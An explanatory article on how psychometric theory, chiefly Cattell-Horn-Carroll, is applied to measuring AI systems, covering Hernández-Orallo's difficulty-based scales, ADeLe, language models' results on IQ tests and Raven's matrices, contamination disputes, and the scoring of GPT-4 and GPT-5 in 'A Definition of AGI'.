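# Psychometric frameworks applied to AI: Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and "A Definition of AGI"

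## Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and Hernández-Orallo's alternative for machines

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory classifies human cognitive abilities, and psychologists use it to design and interpret intelligence tests. It places one general factor at the top, about ten broad abilities under it, and more than 70 narrow abilities under those. Since 2025 AI researchers have also used the theory to score how close AI systems come to general intelligence, most prominently in "A Definition of AGI" by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. But psychologists derived the theory from people's test scores, and it is an open question whether tests based on its categories measure the same abilities in machines.

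An IQ is a raw test score converted using norms, the score distribution of a reference group. It is informative beyond the test because people's mental abilities are correlated. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test and a few puzzles will probably do well on other mental tasks too, including ones that nobody has tested. A language model can give the same answers to the same items, but its abilities need not be correlated in the same way. It might score higher on vocabulary than any person and still fail at something that every person with a good vocabulary can do.

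### How psychologists built the map

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others that seemed unrelated. Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern of positive correlations among scores on all the tests in a battery. Spearman explained it by a general factor, g, and speculated that people differ in a kind of mental energy.

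His student Raymond Cattell thought one factor was too few. He separated fluid reasoning (Gf), the ability to solve new problems that learned knowledge and habits do not answer, from crystallized knowledge (Gc), the knowledge and skills that people acquire through learning and culture. Fluid reasoning peaks at around age 20 and then declines, while knowledge keeps growing. The two are linked because people who reason well pick up knowledge faster. That link comes from how people develop, and a model trained on a large share of the world's text does not develop that way.

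John Horn, Cattell's student, expanded Cattell's two abilities into a longer list. John Carroll then reanalysed more than 460 data sets from earlier studies and published a three-level hierarchy in 1993. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* recounts that Horn and Carroll arrived at essentially the same eight to ten broad abilities by different methods.

The merger of the theories owed much to the practical needs of test publishing. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) traces it to a March 1986 meeting in Dallas between Carroll, Horn and the test author Richard Woodcock, whose Woodcock-Johnson battery became the first individual test built on the Cattell-Horn list. In 1999 Woodcock got Horn and Carroll to accept a joint label, mainly so that teams working on two overlapping test batteries could communicate. McGrew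 likens the union to an arranged marriage. Carroll and Horn both came to resent the suggestion that they had agreed on one theory, and McGrew now recommends the plural, "CHC theories".

Some of the broad abilities, with examples of narrow ones:

| Broad ability | What it covers | Narrow abilities under it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | New problems that learned knowledge does not answer | Induction, deduction, quantitative reasoning |
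| Crystallized knowledge (Gc) | Knowledge and skills from learning and culture | Vocabulary, general information |
| Working memory (Gwm) | Holding and using information for a few seconds | Memory span, attentional control |
| Visual processing (Gv) | Recalling and transforming visual patterns | Visualization, visual memory, closure speed |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing simple tasks quickly | Perceptual speed |

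Researchers are still revising the middle level. Carroll listed eight broad abilities, *Giftedness* counts 16 in a later version, and some specialists think the evidence supports as many as 20. Attention is not a broad ability of its own. *How do we measure attention?* finds it spread across fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed, and notes that it is unclear how the taxonomy relates to the categories of cognitive science.

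### What factor analysis can show

The method behind all this is factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many test scores by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Its close relative, principal component analysis, makes the arithmetic easy to see. Suppose many people take k tests, and every pair of tests correlates at r. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the differences between people as a single number can. Its share of the total variance is

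(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With 12 tests and r = 0.5 the share is 6.5/12, or 54%, and each of the other 11 components takes about 4%. With r = 0 every component would take 8% and there would be no general factor to find. (Factor analysis proper sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test, and would credit the common factor with 50% here.)

The formula uses only correlations, so a large first component is evidence that scores move together but doesn't explain why. According to McGrew, Carroll took a lack of correlation between two tests as a sign that they involve different processes, but was much more cautious about inferring a shared process when tests did correlate.

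Correlations between tests also depend on who takes them. They can be calculated only when many people take the same tests, since one person's 12 scores give no correlations, and they can change with the people tested. *I.G*, a set of research notes on generality by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2018), cites Spearman's finding that his tests correlated at 0.47 on average among people of normal ability and at 0.78 among people of low ability. In a battery of 12 tests, those averages would correspond to a first component that explains roughly 51% and 80% of the variance. Later researchers have contested Spearman's finding, but the dependence on the sample follows from how correlations are calculated. An ability that everyone in the sample has to the same degree produces no factor. For example, among adults who all read fluently, letter recognition explains none of the differences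 in scores, although every written test depends on it.

Two further concepts matter whenever a test moves from people to machines. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers claim for it. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to an ability in the same way in two groups, so that their scores can be compared. In symbols:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

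Equally able test takers should have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. Arithmetic problems written in English fail this condition if one group barely reads English. Psychologists check the condition even among people who share a language. *Age and Sex Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities*, for example, tests it for a CHC battery across ages and between the sexes. The condition is far more doubtful when people are compared with language models, because a person who meets an unfamiliar puzzle has to work out its rule, while a model can reproduce the answer if the puzzle was in its training data.

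### Disputes over the map in people

Psychologists disagree most about g, the general factor at the top of the hierarchy. Horn held that g was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Cattell preferred several general capacities, including fluid reasoning, memory and speed. Carroll defended g and thought it might reflect a biological property that affects how efficiently people process information, but he conceded that it could turn out to be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew addresses this disagreement by separating psychometric g, the statistical factor, from theoretical g, the unknown brain mechanism that might produce it.

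Other psychologists accept g as a number but deny that it is a cause. McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, compare g to an engine's horsepower, which summarises the joint work of the fuel, ignition and cooling systems but is not a part of the engine. They favour theories in which the positive manifold arises from interactions between abilities rather than from a common cause. They analysed 9- to 19-year-olds' scores on the Woodcock-Johnson IV with a network model that contains no g, and the main broad abilities still appeared as clusters of tests. If they are right about the cause, there is little reason to expect a human-like g in a system whose abilities developed differently.

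Some researchers have proposed that fluid reasoning is the same thing as g, the general factor. McGrew's reanalysis of 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 counts against this. Fluid reasoning had a loading of 0.83 on the general factor (a loading works like a correlation between an ability and the factor), and crystallized knowledge had 0.89. A knowledge test is therefore a very good indicator of general ability in people. But people had to learn what they know, so it would be rash to assume the same of an AI system trained on an encyclopedia.

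Criticism of the broad abilities matters more for AI scoring. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom challenged the evidence for CHC theory in 2019, and a wider group around Canivez has argued that, once g is accounted for, the broad scores are unreliable for individuals and add very little information. McGrew and colleagues reply that this conclusion follows partly from the method. Canivez's group uses models in which g acts directly on every test and the broad abilities account only for what g leaves unexplained. In models that place g above the broad abilities, some of the broad abilities help predict achievement in particular school subjects beyond what g predicts. Neither side has settled how much extra prediction is enough to matter, and McGrew and colleagues think both sides are entrenched.

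Critics have also called the evidence circular because the Woodcock-Johnson's developers designed their tests around the theory, then used scores from those tests to confirm it. McGrew, who worked on the revisions himself, accepts that the criticism had some merit in the early years. He points to a later joint analysis of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 people, which supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. This seems to be independent evidence that the groupings do not depend on one publisher's battery. It is a weaker answer to Canivez's objection, because tests can fit neatly into groups and still produce broad scores too noisy to interpret for one child.

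### The Measure of All Minds

Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) covers machines of every design, animals, hybrids and collectives, all of which human testing leaves out. Human norms cannot be used for all of them. An IQ compares a person with other people, and no comparable population of machines exists. If mach IQs were based on machine norms, an engineer could raise the IQ of every existing system by building a thousand weak ones, and the next strong generation would lower them all again, even though the existing systems had not changed.

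His alternative is to anchor measurement in the tasks. The difficulty of a task is the effort of finding a policy, meaning a program for acting, that solves it. Let L(π) be the length of policy π in bits and S(π, μ) the number of steps it takes on task μ. In the form that follows from universal search, a procedure due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, the difficulty of μ is

h(μ) = min [ L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ) ], over all policies π that solve μ acceptably

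The expression in brackets is the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find and run a solution by search. A searcher who knows nothing about the task tries short programs before long ones. There are about 2^L programs of length L, so finding a particular one and running it takes on the order of 2^L × S steps. The calculation uses no human scores. For example, if the solution that takes the fewest steps to find and run is a 20-bit policy that runs for 1,024 steps, the task has difficulty 20 + 10 = 30.

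Hernández-Orallo's agent characteristic curve plots a single system's success rate against task difficulty. The area under the curve is the system's capability. He measures generality separately, by how closely the curve resembles a step, with success on every task up to some difficulty and failure on every task beyond it. If ψ is the capability and m is the integral of difficulty times success rate, the spread of the curve is √(2m − ψ²), and generality is 1 divided by the spread.

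In a hypothetical test with ten difficulty levels, each one unit wide, agent A solves every task up to level 5 and none above it, while agent B solves half the tasks at every level.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success at levels 1 to 5 | 100% | 50% |
| Success at levels 6 to 10 | 0% | 50% |
| Capability (area) | 5 | 5 |
| m | 12.5 | 25 |
| Spread | 0 | 5 |
| Generality | infinite | 0.2 |

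On a test with equally many items per level, both agents score 50%, but only A's success depends on difficulty. If A solves a level-5 task, it can be expected to solve all easier tasks, but the same inference does not hold for B. Hernández-Orallo counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds on it reliably, so B's score is not the result of chance. B might, for example, solve every text task up to level 10 and fail every image task, even at level 1.

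Generality in this sense is a property of one agent, while g is a property of a population. If every member of a population has a step-shaped curve, tasks cannot correlate negatively and a positive manifold follows. In one case Hernández-Orallo works through, single tasks correlate at about 0.47 on average, and tests made of randomly grouped tasks at above 0.99. But adding a different amount of noise to each of many copies of a perfect agent can also produce a perfect g, even though no copy's success follows difficulty. A strong general factor across AI models would therefore not establish that any one of them is general.

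A weakness of the scheme, which Hernández-Orallo acknowledges, is that stretching the difficulty axis changes the capability scores. Squaring the difficulties, so that the axis runs from 0 to 100, gives A an area of 25 and B an area of 50, while taking logarithms puts A ahead. The tie at 5 holds only if the original units are the right ones. Measuring difficulty in bits of search gives a principled unit, but one must also be able to compute it. The step count in the formula makes the search possible in principle, if one can check a solution, but the search takes about 2^h steps, or around 10^30 for a difficulty of 100.

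Even an exact value might not match what we usually mean by difficulty. People recognise faces effortlessly, but the task would rank as very difficult on this measure because any program that does it from scratch is long. The score also depends on which tasks the tester chooses. B's 50% is an average over text and images in equal parts, and a tester who cares mostly about text would report a much more capable agent.

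### ADeLe: demand scales written in advance

The successor work, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025), keeps the curves but uses rubrics to rate a task's demands instead of computing its difficulty. Each of the 18 rubrics has a scale from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. The team had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and called the result ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. On a sample of items, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five human raters.

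Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors started from a list of abilities that drew on human psychology, animal cognition and AI, rather than adopting the full CHC framework. They argue that working memory and processing speed are not very informative about AI. They also give attention its own scale, though CHC theory does not treat it as a broad ability.

A model's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences, with 62% of the relevant items correct. If a tester repeated the hardest of those items 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change it either. This is the main advantage over factor analysis, which the ADeLe Team wrote in 2026 needs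 a stable population and a diverse set of tests and has neither in AI. If a whole generation of models shares or lacks a capability, that capability explains no differences between them, so factor analysis does not detect it.

The scales can also be used to check construct validity. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are said to measure with the demands of their items, and found that nine, including the LSAT (the American law school admission test), measured none of the abilities claimed for them.

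Zhou and colleagues then tested whether demand levels predict 15 models' success on single items. They measured the quality of the predictions with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Items to predict | AUROC, weighted average over 15 models |
|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| From tasks held out of training | 0.81 |
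| From whole benchmarks held out of training | 0.75 |

A fine-tuned language model that read the full text of each question did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on held-out ones, at 0.79. This is good evidence that the demand ratings capture something that carries over to new tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. But Zhou and colleagues report 0.88 for GPT-4o as an AUROC on familiar tasks, and their figure for held-out tasks is 0.85.

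In the ability profiles, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved in models trained to reason step by step before answering. This pattern closely resembles the split between crystallized knowledge and fluid reasoning, but it cannot show that the split exists in machines, because the researchers wrote separate rubrics for knowledge and reasoning before they tested any models.

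ADeLe does not use human norms, but it still depends on human judgments about what makes a task demanding, because human experts worded the levels and volume is defined in terms of human working time. Version 1.0 covers only text, has about 300 usable items on modelling other minds, and has too few very hard items to find the limits of the best models tested. The strongest of these was OpenAI's o1, which later systems have surpassed.

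## What happens when language models take human IQ tests and Raven's matrices

A more familiar approach than ADeLe is to give a language model an intelligence test written for people, then use human norms to convert its score into an IQ as if a person had taken the test.

### From raw score to IQ

An IQ gives a test taker's position in the reference group, usually people of the same age, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

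IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the raw score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference group. If people in their late twenties average 40 points with a standard deviation of 8, someone of that age with 56 points is two standard deviations above the mean and has an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the group.

An IQ of 130 means only that the model got as many points as a person who outscores 98% of the reference group. We need separate evidence that the model would also match such a person on other mental tasks, because the positive correlation between scores on different mental tests (the positive manifold) is a finding about people.

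### A matrix item as picture and as text

Raven's matrices, which date from 1938, are the standard test of fluid reasoning. The taker sees a three-by-three grid of figures with one cell empty and chooses the missing figure from, typically, eight options. A fairly easy item might look like this, with drawings in place of the words:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 circle | 2 squares | 3 triangles |
| 1 square | 2 triangles | 3 circles |
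| 1 triangle | 2 circles | ? |

The test taker first has to notice that the cells differ in number and shape. The number rises from one to three along each row, so the missing cell holds three figures. Each shape fills one cell per row, and the last row still lacks squares, so the answer is three squares. Harder items combine more rules or make the third cell a logical combination of the first two.

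A tester can show a model a whole test item as one image, with the answer options underneath, or convert the item to text. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu used text versions called "digit matrices", which have digits in place of figures. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give a simple example in which the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5, and 4 5 followed by a blank, which the solver should fill with 6.

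Text versions remove part of the task. A reader of the table above learns from its wording that the relevant features are number and shape, whereas a person looking at drawings has to work that out. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, say only that the text format "arguably" preserves the demands of fluid reasoning.

### Scores on whole batteries

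*Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 models a 14-part IQ test from 1996. Small models, with about 7 billion parameters, scored 89 to 110, and the largest scored 111 to 131. The top models scored about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. The models included GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, so these scores are out of date.

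The unevenness of the scores is more interesting than their level. Every model scored zero on counting shapes hidden in a larger pattern, and none got more than 20% on finding the missing number in a sequence. A person with a visual IQ of 103 would be unlikely to score zero on one of the visual parts. Scores also depended on instructions users never saw. Bing Chat's creative, precise and balanced modes ran on the same underlying model, but the creative mode reached an IQ of up to 132 and the balanced mode did worst, so it is not obvious which score would be the model's IQ.

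*The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024) used a better test, the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which clinicians use for individual assessment. Trained psychologists scored ten models' answers according to the manual and converted the scores using the norms for ages 25 to 29. The team found no faithful way to give the processing speed tests, so under the manual's rules they could not calculate a full-scale IQ. The indexes have a mean of 100, and their subtests have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.

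| | Gemini Nano | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension index | 89 | 141 | 145 |
| Working memory index | 95 | 150 | 145 |
| Perceptual reasoning index | not given | 58 | 81 |
| Information (subtest) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Similarities (subtest) | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Matrix reasoning (subtest) | not given | 1 | 8 |

GPT-4o's verbal index is 83 points above its perceptual index. According to *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, about 0.2% of the norming sample had a gap of that size. An average of the two indexes would be close to 100 and would describe the model very poorly.

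Gemini Nano, a small model for phones, scored at the 99.9th percentile on general information and at the 0.1th on Similarities, where the taker explains what two things, such as a kite and an airplane, have in common. McGrew's reanalysis found that knowledge is a very good indicator of general ability in people, but in this model it indicated very little about performance on even another verbal subtest.

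The working memory scores lack measurement invariance between people and models, because a person hears a string of digits once and has to hold it in mind, while a model can copy the string from its prompt. Galatzer-Levy and his co-authors acknowledge that access to the full text gave models an advantage in some tests.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, measured how much a record of earlier moves helps people in a spatial memory task. The taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses points for pointless moves. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory, mostly failing because they forgot, and 0.98 when they could see the record. The models always had the record, but several scored near zero on the hard version with images because they failed to use the information in it.

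### Failures of perception and failures of reasoning

A model that misreads a picture will get a matrix item wrong however well it reasons, so a low score on picture items could reflect poor perception or poor reasoning. Posing the same kind of problem in words and in pictures is the cleanest way to separate the two causes. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 items in each format. In these items, the solver learns which combinations of shapes balance on a scale and works out what would balance a new one. The same benchmark has 45 new picture items modelled partly on Raven's matrices. Items in all three tests have five answer options, so guessing yields 20%.

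| Gemini model | Scales in words | Scales in pictures | Matrix-type patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46% | 31% | 29% |
| 1.5 Pro | 62% | 28% | 36% |
| 2.5 Flash | 87% | 69% | 53% |
| 2.5 Pro | 90% | 69% | 62% |
| 3.0 Flash | 95% | 92% | 84% |
| 3.1 Pro | 97% | 97% | 80% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro solved most of the problems presented in words but was near chance on those presented as pictures, as one would expect if perception was limiting it. Galatzer-Levy et al. interpret the gap between language and vision as a fundamental architectural limit and doubt that scaling alone will remove it. Their own results on this task suggest otherwise, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 of 39 items in both formats. The evidence for their view is stronger on a test of spotting what is missing from a picture, where accuracy rose only from 53% to 80% over the six models.

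Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on matrices in text and image formats. The models did better on text, while people did better on images. People scored 81% on the images in earlier research and about 44% on the text items, which only nine people tried. The team concludes that the weakness with images comes from the models and not the task. But the two sets contained different items. The text items were grids of character strings with rules such as "an even number of vowels", which is an unusual pattern for people to look for. The team argues that both sets measure fluid reasoning because fluid reasoning by definition does not depend on the format. The definition is correct, but it does not show that any particular text item measures fluid reasoning.

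The spatial memory task gives better evidence of a perception problem. GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when the testers added a text description containing no new information. In the matrix tasks, models' written reasoning also referred to visual features that did not exist. Other errors look like reasoning failures. Some models passed over a simple rule and invented a more sweeping one, such as an overall symmetry.

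Scores also depended on the answer format. When the models had to write the missing string instead of choosing it from eight options, GPT-5 rose from 54% to 61% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 39%. The format therefore changed which of the two models ranked higher, though it has little to do with fluid reasoning. The testers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in four models, which improved accuracy on the multiple-choice text items. Human testing has no comparable variation because everyone takes a test under the same fixed procedure.

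### Contamination and the dispute over altered items

Norms also assume that the items are new to the test taker. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, breaks that assumption. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the items and would solve a share p of the rest by reasoning. Its score is

c + (1 − c)p

Raven's original set had only 108 problems and has circulated for decades, so memorisation is a serious possibility. If a model has memorised the answers to half the items on a test and can solve 40% of the rest, it scores 70%. A psychologist using a norms table would interpret that score as the reasoning ability of someone who solves 70% of unfamiliar items.

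New items are the obvious remedy for memorisation. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) point out that they designed the digit matrices from scratch and that GPT-3 still outperformed their human participants, which is good evidence against plain memorisation. Lewis and Mitchell raised a different objection. They altered the matrices in ways that leave the reasoning the same, then gave them to about 300 people and two GPT models.

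| | Original digits | Symbols for digits | Empty cell moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, so the models were not relying on familiar digits. But when the empty cell could be anywhere in the grid instead of always at the end, the models' scores fell by about 33 points, while people's scores did not fall. GPT-4 correctly named the position of the empty cell in nine out of nine cases, so it had not simply misunderstood the format. It seems to have been good at continuing a pattern but much worse at using the same pattern to fill a gap, a weakness that would not show up in a test with the empty cell always at the end.

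In a related task, the solver sees that "a b c d" becomes "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way. When critics shuffled the alphabet, GPT-4's accuracy dropped. Webb and colleagues reply that a shuffled alphabet also requires counting positions in a list, which language models are known to do poorly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it did about as well as people, and it used the code only to find the letters' positions.

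An altered item can indeed be harder for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. It is less clear that this explains the results here, since Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet. It also does not explain the results with the moved gap, which requires no counting. Both sides used models that are now several generations old, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason at length, so their method is more useful today than their scores.

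Testers can also keep items offline, which protects better against copies in the training data than publishing new items does. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar problems, because programs can generate Raven-type items in any quantity. High scores after such training might be what Gignac and Szodorai call "artificial achievement", a term that *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* also uses.

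A text item can test more than crystallized knowledge, even though it draws on language the model has learned, because understanding the words of a problem is not the same as knowing its answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reduces the role of knowledge by having models write and repair proofs about meaningless symbols, in a notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition, but it was consistently in the bottom half of the 24 models tested. On one proof-writing task it scored 6%, while the related model o3 scored 22%.

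Arkoudas and Batzoglou go a little too far in saying that their problems require fluid intelligence because they are entirely abstract. Abstract items remove the need for facts about the world, but practice can still improve performance on them. Textbooks are full of elementary logic proofs, and a model trained on many of them has learned useful habits.

### Equal scores from different processes

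A model that reads new items correctly and matches a person's score may still have reached the answers in a different way. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and to agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. The team then trained classifiers to tell people from agents on those 13 tasks. Classifiers that used only scores had an average AUROC of 0.55, close to chance. The average rose to 0.88 with measures of how participants worked, such as the order of their clicks or how often they repeated a choice that had just been rewarded.

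Some of that difference may come from the interface, because the agents worked from still screenshots. Resemblance on these measures would not prove much either, because models can be trained to produce it. When Rmus and colleagues trained models directly on the process measures, the models resembled people much more closely on the training tasks, but most of that improvement disappeared on other tasks.

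Shah and colleagues recommend checking whether a model and people find the same things difficult. Haznitrama and colleagues did this for their spatial memory task and a card-sorting task, in which the test-taker has to discover a hidden rule and notice when it changes. For each person and model, they ranked the versions of the tasks by difficulty. Two people's rankings typically correlated at 0.79. The rankings of the two strongest models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, correlated with people's at 0.79 and 0.72, which counts against the idea that models always differ from people in what they find difficult. The correlations for the other eight models were near zero or negative.

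The most direct test of what an IQ score means, however, is whether it predicts performance on other tasks. In the same study, accuracy on image matrices correlated at 0.87 across six models with accuracy on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles, but at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 general benchmarks. In people, a matrix test that predicted performance on other puzzles but almost nothing else would not count as a measure of general intelligence. With so few models, adding one more could change either correlation considerably.

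## How "A Definition of AGI" scores GPT-4 and GPT-5

Raven's matrices test only one of the broad abilities in CHC theory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) grades AI systems on most of the others as well. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". Its AGI Score measures progress towards that level, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%.

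"A Definition of AGI" came out in October 2025. Its 33 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the language model critic Gary Marcus, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the CHC psychometrician Kevin McGrew. McGrew's involvement is a good reason to trust the paper's account of CHC theory, but a much weaker reason to think the theory fits machines, since his evidence comes from people.

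### Ten abilities, graded by judgement

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 percentage points.

| Ability | Nearest CHC ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Crystallized knowledge (Gc) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing (Grw) | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning (Gf) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Working memory (Gwm) | 2 | 4 |
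| Long-term memory storage | Long-term storage (Gl) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Retrieval fluency (Gr) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Visual processing (Gv) | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing (Ga) | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Processing speed (Gs) | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points in the top three rows, which cover things that people mostly learn at school, but only 28 of the 70 points in the other rows.

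Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give examples and leave people to judge whether a system can do it. They provide no dataset to download and no program that computes the score. A tester might play the first 18 seconds of "White Christmas" and ask for the next word, or show the film *Wicked* and ask who took credit for making a character levitate. For many tasks, they add a threshold on an existing benchmark or exam. For example, a system gets full marks in science if it earns the top grade in two of three subjects on the American Advanced Placement exams. Graders are then supposed to check for contamination by rewording questions or using similar new ones.

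This makes the definition more durable than a benchmark, since a grader can switch to a newer test when an old one stops being useful. But two competent graders can reach different totals, as the authors expect, so a gap of a few points between two systems means little unless the same people graded both.

Many of the points are also all or nothing. GPT-5 gets 0 of 2 for visual reasoning, but those points require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks. One of the five tests reading clocks, so a system that passed the other four but couldn't read clocks would also get 0.

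Full marks require more than the definition suggests. Often only about the top fifth of students who take an Advanced Placement exam get the highest grade, and full marks for induction require the 90th percentile. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% describes a highly proficient person, not just anyone with a degree. Most well-educated adults would probably score below 100%, so a system could match a typical one and still not count as AGI.

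### On-the-spot reasoning

The category closest to fluid reasoning has five parts.

| Part | Main test | Points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic problems in words | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | Raven's matrices, in words and in pictures | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 90% on Natural Plan and on block-stacking problems | 1 | 0 | 1 |
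| Adaptation | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Theory of mind means working out what other people know or believe. In one example, a can of crisps contains mould, and the question is whether a shopper who picks it up is likely to know about the mould. A planning problem might be to find a 14-day route through three cities that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend. The card-sorting test again involves a hidden rule that changes.

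The induction score is the only one of the five that uses human norms. The authors keep two private sets of matrices, each in a verbal and a visual version, and average the system's percentiles over the two sets. For each version, a system gets 0 points below the 50th percentile, 1 point from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 points at the 90th or above. A rise from the 50th percentile to the 89th therefore adds no points.

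The results table gives only the sum of the scores on the two formats. GPT-5's 2 points could mean that it did better than 90% of people on the verbal items and worse than average on the picture items, or that it was moderately above average on both. Only the first would point to perception as the main weakness.

The category only partly overlaps with CHC's fluid reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues link deduction and induction to narrow abilities in the theory, but name no counterparts for theory of mind, planning and adaptation. GPT-5 gets 4 of the 6 points with a CHC counterpart and 3 of the other 4, so the added abilities barely affect its result in this category. The category has no separate part for quantitative reasoning, which CHC theory places under fluid reasoning. "A Definition of AGI" also links its mathematics category to deduction as well as to mathematical knowledge, so GPT-5's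 10 out of 10 in mathematics may include a good deal of fluid reasoning.

A bigger problem is that the tasks may not be new to the system. The category is meant to test how a system handles new tasks, but the thresholds for deduction, theory of mind and planning all rest on published benchmarks. GPT-5 got full marks on those three parts and lost points on the private matrices and the card sorting. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would weak vision and trouble with interactive tasks. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

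"A Definition of AGI" notes that fluid reasoning tests strongly predict people's performance on other cognitive tests, but that this correlation need not hold for AI. It therefore does not treat fluid reasoning as a guide to the other abilities, and gives every ability the same weight. The paper uses CHC theory's categories without the correlations that psychologists used to find them.

### Memory and "capability contortions"

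The most striking result is that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0 on every part of long-term memory storage. The tester presents information in one session and asks about it in a new one, typically after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. The system might have to name a face, retell the plot of a 3,000-word story, apply a cipher it learned earlier or recall at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words.

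An ordinary language model fails such tests because its weights stay fixed after training and a new session starts without the text of the old one. Developers work around this by putting long documents or whole codebases in the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because it uses a strong ability to compensate for a weak one. They argue that very long prompts are expensive, can overload the model's attention and cannot hold weeks of accumulated experience.

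The other example in "A Definition of AGI" is web or document search, which developers use to reduce hallucinations (confident false statements). Search can hide a model's inability to reliably retrieve what it already knows. The AGI Score therefore tests retrieval with search switched off, and a system must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5 got 0 of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations and 4 of 6 for fluency, which covers tasks like listing uses for a pencil in a minute.

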